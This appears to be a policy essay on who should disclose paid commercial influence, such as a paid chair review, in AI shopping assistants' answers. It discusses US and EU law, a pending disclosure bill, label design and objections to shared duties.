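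If a notice appeared on every answer that cites at least one page disclosing a commercial tie, it would appear on 86 per cent of answers to shopping questions, according to the GetCited figures. Users would soon ignore it, much as they ignore the fixed banners that *TourMart* describes, which leave the recommendation beneath them unchanged. Marking only answers built mostly on such pages would cover between 5 and 17 per cent, but would miss an answer whose top choice came from a single paid review. It would be better to put the notice beside the claim it applies to, such as "best for lumbar support", than at the bottom of the page.

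Disclosure could start with the small source label, which could show "Paid review" or "Earns commission" beside the site's name. Software could add those words whatever the model writes. The two notices should differ, since a commission on sales and a fee for first place give the buyer different reasons for doubt. Operators already go further for ads they sell. Qiu and Mei report that Copilot introduces its ads with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", which explains how the ad relates to the conversation.

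No label on a product covers every effect of a paid review. Qiu and Mei distinguish promoting a product from framing an answer. A paid review might lead the model to treat lumbar support as the most important feature of a chair and to rank all the chairs by it. The maker's chair would then come first on merit, but by a standard the maker had paid to promote. The buyer would see a tag on the source but could not tell that the review had shaped the whole comparison.

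Stating who paid in the sentence itself may help more than adding a label. If the assistant says "A review paid for by the manufacturer ranks this chair first," the buyer doesn't form a false belief that a label would have to correct. The disclosure also remains when the buyer copies the answer into an email or hears it from a voice assistant.

Very few of Tang, Sun and colleagues' participants clicked on the disclosure, but several asked the chatbot about the ads, how it targeted them and how it made money. An assistant could keep a record of the notices on the pages it used and consult it to answer such questions. Without that record, a model asked whether anybody paid for the chair review might guess, or say that it knows of no payment, which a buyer could easily take to mean that there was none.

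## Who should owe the duty: proposals and objections

When an assistant relies on a paid chair review, the duty to tell the buyer about the payment could fall on the maker that bought the review, the site that published it, a tool or advertising network that supplied the listing, or the operator of the assistant. The notice reaches the buyer only if someone writes it and the assistant passes it on, and no single party controls both steps. Existing law covers the maker and the site fairly well but does much less about the operator, which a bill in the US Congress would regulate directly.

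### American law and text that only an agent reads

A seller can be liable for deceiving people it never deals with. The Supreme Court decided this in *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a case about underwear with labels such as "Natural Wool". Some of it was only 10 per cent wool. The retailers who bought it from the manufacturer knew what the labels meant in the trade, but the Court upheld the FTC's order because the labels misled shoppers. It held that a person who "furnishes another with the means of consummating a fraud" is a wrongdoer. The FTC still uses this doctrine, known as "means and instrumentalities", against companies that supply deceptive material for others to pass on.

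Private fraud law has a similar rule. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, someone who lies to one person can be liable to another if the speaker had reason to expect the "substance" of the lie to reach and influence that other person. The rule suits assistants, which usually pass on the substance of a review rather than its exact words.

On this view, the assistant is in the retailers' position. The chair maker pays for the review because it expects assistants to summarise it for buyers, and a GEO firm's promise to get the chair into AI answers would be good evidence of that expectation. The current FTC is wary of extending the doctrine to general-purpose tools, as Mufarrige made clear in defending its retreat from the Rytr order. The case for applying the doctrine is stronger for the paid review than for Rytr's writing software, because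 the review is already misleading and the chair maker knows why.

The opposing argument is that the FTC's tests assume a human reader, and the "reasonable consumer" never saw the review. In *Winsted*, shoppers read the manufacturer's own label, whereas the chair buyer reads an assistant's sentences, which the maker did not write and could not check. The more the assistant adds, the weaker the link between the maker and what the buyer reads. If the assistant invented a claim that physiotherapists love the chair, the maker would have a good defence to liability for it.

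The FTC explains "clear and conspicuous" in terms of type size, contrast and speaking speed, so a publisher can't tell whether a line of text, a link attribute or a data field would meet the standard when the reader is software. A company might argue that it had no fair notice of what the law required. The hotel group Wyndham made a similar argument about data security, and a federal appeals court rejected it in 2015. The argument is also weaker for a publisher that used no label than for one that chose the wrong kind.

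The case for liability seems stronger when a person reads the answer and acts on it, although no American court appears to have ruled on the question. It is weaker when an agent reads the review, picks the chair and pays without showing anyone its reasons, because nobody then holds a false belief about that particular chair. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a binding contract even if no individual reviewed what it did. Holding the buyer to the purchase while ignoring the deception that led to it would be odd, but the act deals with contracts and does not treat a program's mistake as its user's belief. The FTC could use its power over unfair practices, which depends on injury rather than belief. It has long accepted that a small harm to many people can count as substantial.

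### What regulators have told companies that run agents

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has given the most direct guidance, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026). It tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. An agent must not mislead customers through what it says or leaves out. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

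In one of the CMA's examples, a deal-comparison service uses an agent that asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest match. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. A shopping assistant is similar, but the links in the example are the service's own, and the guidance does not cover an agent that relies on a review somebody else paid for. In another example, a business that uses an agent to run its marketing should correct the agent if it fails to make influencers label their endorsements. A chair maker could therefore not avoid responsibility for unlabelled reviews by blaming the agent that ordered them.

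In July 2026 the FTC published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which addresses companies that steer a model away from its best answer without telling users. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the draft. The FTC's announcement focused on "undisclosed ideological objectives" rather than advertising.

The legal reasoning still applies to advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that companies market their models as giving the best answer they can, so secretly putting another aim first can deceive users. This reasoning is not aimed at ordinary errors. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a company can avoid deception by disclosing its other aims, if the disclosure is clear enough to change what users expect. The further the aim is from what users would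 otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

An operator that secretly told its model to favour sponsors would fit this reasoning well. An operator whose assistant relied on the paid chair review without identifying it as paid would not, because the operator made no decision to favour the maker. An operator that knew its software was discarding payment notices but did not fix it would fit partly.

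Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, accepted the draft's central idea that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when it was designed with aims they would not expect, but objected that other parts of the draft depart from the FTC's usual analysis. The comment period closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the comments as being processed. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version, which would only explain how the agency interprets existing law.

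### European law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers the paid chair review more directly than Section 5 does. Its list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances includes using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. An authority does not have to show that the practice affected anyone's purchase. In a 2021 case involving the fashion retailer Peek & Cloppenburg, the EU's Court of Justice held that anything of value can count as payment, such as free use of photographs. The directive also treats anyone who acts on a trader's behalf as a trader, which would include a GEO firm.

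The directive requires a notice that the consumer can identify, so a code that only software can read would not be enough. A visible notice would meet this requirement even if every assistant that read the page ignored it.

The same list bans search results that hide advertising or payments for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a product receives, whatever technology is used to present it, so a chatbot's list of five chairs could qualify. But the law that added this ban explains it in terms of payments to the provider of the search function. The ban would therefore cover an operator that sold the top place in its answers, but probably not the chair maker's deal with a review site if the operator knew nothing about the deal.

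Article 26(2) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial, and then to mark the post so that others can identify it as commercial in real time. A platform here means a service that publishes what its users supply. The rule covers a paid chair review on YouTube, but not an article that a magazine commissions and publishes on its own site.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed rewriting much of this law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed act would repeal the directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Commission could then enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

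Article 11 of the proposal would require influencers to label each promotional communication "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". On platforms, they would also have to use the declaration tool that the Digital Services Act already requires. Brands would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that their influencers comply. Although the Commission wrote these rules for human audiences, fixed wording and platform declarations would also make paid posts easier for software to recognise.

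The article may not cover sites that sellers build for machines. It defines influencer marketing as the work of traders who use "their popularity among their audience" to promote products for payment. A review site that exists for assistants to cite, and has no regular readers, has little such popularity. The re-enacted ban on disguised editorial content would still apply to it.

The proposal's rule on deceptive interfaces could have more effect on operators. Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and would let the Commission add specific practices to a blacklist later. Consumer groups could argue that an assistant deceives its users if it receives a notice that a review was paid for and then presents the review as an ordinary source. Nothing in the published summaries suggests that the Commission had this case in mind.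 *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal's level of protection still needs to be examined.

Companies have resisted new rules from the start. In *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Goutbeek (2025) reported that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already dealt with the harms in question. They have a point about the chair maker and the review site, since the directive already bans the undisclosed review. They are less convincing about assistants, because no current EU rule clearly requires an assistant to pass on a publisher's notice.

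The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. If they adopt the act, it would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

The American bill puts its main duty on operators. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, introduced it in late August 2026 as H.R. 10146. His office presents the bill as applying to chatbots the openness that the law already requires of advertising on television, in print and on social media (*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose*, 2026). Two consumer organisations endorsed it. The bill tracker PolicySoup lists it as being with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and shows no further activity (*AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January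 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would require disclosure in four situations from companies that run a consumer chatbot or a generated search summary for consumers and have more than 50,000 monthly users.

| An operator must disclose when an answer | Office-chair example |
|---|---|
| Mentions a product under a commercial arrangement | The maker pays for its chair to appear |
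| Gives general advice that such an arrangement influenced | An answer about back pain stresses lumbar support because of a payment |
| Uses a prompt, retrieved source or training data that a third party supplied or funded under such an arrangement | The assistant relies on the paid review |
| Contains an affiliate link or referral code | The answer links to a shop through a tool's commission code |

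The notice would have to appear with or before the relevant content, be visible without scrolling and state the kind of relationship. It would also have to remain attached when a user saves, exports or shares the conversation. Operators would keep a register of the commercial arrangements that influence their answers, and users could ask whether any of these arrangements applied to an answer in a conversation.

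Whether the third trigger covers the chair review depends on the term "commercial arrangement", which the bill defines as an exchange of money or other benefits that "influences the content of an AI-generated response", without specifying who the parties must be. The maker's payment to the review site fits that wording. The bill's definition of "sponsored content", however, requires a deal between the operator and a third party. Courts often presume that lawmakers who include a limit in one definition and omit it from another did so on purpose, which favours reading "commercial arrangement" broadly.

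Other parts of the bill favour the narrow reading. Its stated purpose is to require disclosure of "sponsored content", and an operator can hardly keep a real-time register of deals between third parties. Magaziner's announcement also refers to companies that paid for favourable treatment. The bill is therefore unclear about the kind of text that GEO firms sell, and either Congress or the FTC, which would write the detailed regulations, would need to clarify this.

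Under the broad reading, the bill would have a serious flaw, because its basic duty has no exception for payments that the operator could not have known about. An injured user could claim up to $1,000 for each violation, or the actual loss if that was greater. If the assistant recommended the chair to 1,000 buyers because of an unlabelled paid review, the operator could owe them $1 million even though someone else had hidden the payment. Printing "sources may be paid" on every answer would not protect the operator, because the bill requires it to disclose the specific relationship. It might instead stop using independent review sites and rely on large publishers that promised to cover its losses.

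Congress could fix this by requiring an operator to disclose a payment between other parties only if the operator knows of it or the source comes with a readable notice. The fourth trigger already works much like this, since an operator can see a referral code in its own answer.

### Four places for the duty

The case for putting the first duty on the chair maker is the strongest, because the maker always knows about the payment. It can require a label in the same contract that sets the fee, just as Lord & Taylor's contracts required a hashtag. If it bought 12 reviews, it is the only party that knows about all of them, so it can have every site name the same payer. But if the duty fell on the maker alone, the notice would depend on a company that expects to lose sales by it. The maker also can't control what the assistant writes.

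The review site controls the page, so it can put the notice beside the ranking as well as at the top, which keeps the notice attached when software splits the article into passages. The site may not always know about the payment, for instance when a GEO firm pays a freelance writer who submits the article as independent work. A site could reasonably ask its writers to declare any payments, and should not be liable for a lie it had no reason to suspect. Sites are also numerous and easy to replace.

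A shopping tool or advertising network knows only what it sold. If a chair maker paid the tool to list its chair first, only the tool and the maker can tell the assistant, so the tool should attach a notice to that item. Some lawmakers want to go further with companies that display ads. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7548 (119th)* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill, the Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act, that would prohibit online platforms from displaying fraudulent or deceptive ads. Such a duty makes the company check what it is paid to show. That is fair to ask of a network that takes money for each placement, but much less fair to ask of a search tool that returns a page it was not paid to include.

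The operator usually knows least about the payment, but it is the only party that communicates with the buyer. It also decides whether its software keeps notices during retrieval, and whether the interface can show them without relying on the model. Operators with many users are few and easy to identify, so a regulator can test them all. Operators could meet a duty to keep and relay the notices they receive, but not a duty to discover every payment.

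Shared duties work only if it is clear who is responsible for each failure. The table assigns each failure to the party that could have prevented it.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The maker and the site agreed to publish without a notice | Both |
| The maker required a notice, and the site left it out | The site, and the maker if it never checked |
| The site put the notice in an image that ordinary software cannot read | The site |
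| The tool sold first place and returned the chair as an ordinary result | The tool, and the maker if it knew |
| The page had a readable notice, but retrieval discarded it | The operator |
| The model received the notice, but the answer repeated the praise without it | The operator |

The third and fifth rows depend on an agreed format. Until publishers know which notices operators will read, the two can blame each other when a notice goes missing. A regulator could resolve this by naming one or two acceptable formats, such as a plain sentence beside the claim and a matching field in the page's code.

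### Labels within answers

In a June 2026 position paper, Wen and colleagues place the duty on the operator, whose assistant would mark answers that rest on commercial sources. They also want policymakers to clarify that undisclosed commercial influence in a generated answer can be deceptive marketing.

The duty would be triggered by unambiguous signals, such as affiliate or tracking codes in links, the "sponsored" attribute, and data fields that state who funded a page, but never by a glowing tone alone.

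Operators would tune the system on pages whose commercial ties people had already checked. They would aim for high precision, publish the error rates with their margins of uncertainty, and repeat the process as sellers changed tactics. Suppose an operator checks 200 of its markers and finds 190 correct. Its estimated precision is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 91 to 97. That sample would support a promise of at least 90 per cent precision, but not one of at least 95.

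A marker based on these signals should state only what they establish. A "sponsored" attribute, for example, may belong to a banner beside an honest review, so the marker could read "This page contains a sponsored link".

The proposal would also let any page in the model's context trigger a marker, so most shopping answers would carry one. Limiting markers to pages that support a main claim would make them rarer and more useful, but the operator would then need a reliable way to tell which page supported which claim.

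Wen and colleagues also want operators to demote or exclude sources that hide paid influence, much as search engines do with paid links, and to give open contributors higher trust scores. Without such penalties, markers would appear only on answers that relied on honest publishers. Their proposal to require attribution whenever "optimization is present" goes too far. It would cover a chair maker that rewrites its own product page so that software can find the dimensions, even though the company has nothing to disclose.

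### Objections and replies

Critics of such markers argue that any yes-or-no label will miss some paid text or flag some unpaid text, so a broad scheme will label too much. Wen and colleagues accept this trade-off but reply that it justifies labeling narrowly rather than leaving commercial influence hidden. Narrow labeling works for pages that carry a notice in plain words or code, but it misses paid reviews that carry none, and buyers could come to believe that an answer without a marker is free of advertising. An operator should therefore describe the marker as a report of what publishers have disclosed.

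The second objection is that a notice can make people doubt accurate information, which is why Wen and colleagues would test the wording first. Disclosure is meant to cause some loss of trust, since buyers should give less weight to paid praise, but it shouldn't make them doubt the chair's stated width. Putting the notice beside the praise and leaving it off the measurements would help prevent that.

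American free-speech law limits what the government can make companies say. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the reprimand of a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A payment notice on the chair review easily meets this test.

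The lenient test fits a notice from the operator less well. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply that test to a notice about services that the speaker did not provide. An operator that has to report the chair maker's deal with a review site is also describing someone else's business, in an answer nobody paid it to write. The ACLU (2026), commenting on the FTC's draft statement, pointed out that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models as speech or editorial activity, but not others. A court that put shopping advice in the protected group might demand a stronger justification for a compulsory notice. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) was more hostile to the draft, comparing it to the FTC's failed 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children.

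Lawmakers can reduce this risk by limiting the operator's duty to cases where the assistant repeats a source's praise, and by letting a few words from the publisher's own notice satisfy it. The FTC can also act without requiring any particular words. If an operator advertises its recommendations as independent while knowingly dropping payment notices, the FTC can challenge that claim, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

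Businesses also object to the cost. After the Commission published its proposal, three European retail associations asked lawmakers to enforce existing rules and spare law-abiding companies new burdens, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). But the duty would be light for a small review site, which already has to tell human readers about the payment. Adding the same fact to the page's code might take five minutes per article, or about four hours a year for a site with 50 paid articles, and publishing software could add it automatically. Complicated forms would be a burden, as would liability for payments that a writer concealed. The American bill's threshold of 50,000 monthly users would spare small operators, who have less money for testing.

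The duty is harder to enforce against sellers abroad. The FTC Act covers foreign practices that cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, but the FTC may struggle to collect anything from a GEO firm with no American assets. If the duty rested on sellers and publishers alone, some would move their business out of reach. The operator can still read a foreign site's notices, and can stop using a site that a regulator or the operator's own investigators have caught hiding payments. An excluded site loses its value to advertisers wherever it is based, but exclusion doesn't help with a new site that nobody has caught yet.

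Operators have mixed interests in disclosure. One objection to giving them the duty is that they could lose users' trust or advertising income by disclosing more. But an operator that sells labelled ads below its answers also loses business when a chair maker can buy a place inside the answer more cheaply from a review site. The operator gains by exposing that payment, but not by exposing payments it receives itself. Any law should therefore treat the operator's own deals more strictly than payments between others, by not accepting ignorance as an excuse and by giving regulators access to the operator's records.

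Outsiders can check whether operators relay other people's payment notices. Without seeing the model or its instructions, a regulator could collect 400 answers that repeat a recommendation from a page with a readable payment notice and count those that omit the payment. If 30 per cent omitted it, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points.

The last objection is that better retrieval will make labels unnecessary. Its supporters could point to two systems that Wen and colleagues cite. Self-RAG trains a model to criticise the passages it retrieves before it answers, and Oreo rewrites retrieved passages to remove irrelevant material. Both may keep poor or false text out of the answer. But commercial optimisation often relies on accurate text that breaks no rule, and checking for errors gives no grounds to reject it.

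Qiu and Mei raise a related doubt when they match remedies to types of influence. They recommend disclosure for ads that an operator sells, and platform security against outsiders who steer a model through retrieved documents without the operator's help. The chair maker belongs to the second group. Security measures suit hidden instructions and invented brands, but an honest article with an undisclosed sponsor contains no attack to stop. Disclosure suits that article better, even though the operator sold nothing.

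When a payment has shaped the whole comparison, better retrieval may still help where a label cannot. Wen and colleagues propose an "Alternative evidence" switch that would show the buyer other sources the system had retrieved independently for the same question. If the chair dropped from first to fourth when the assistant used those sources, the buyer would learn how much the recommendation depended on the original ones. The switch would work only if the second set of pages did not come from the same sponsor.
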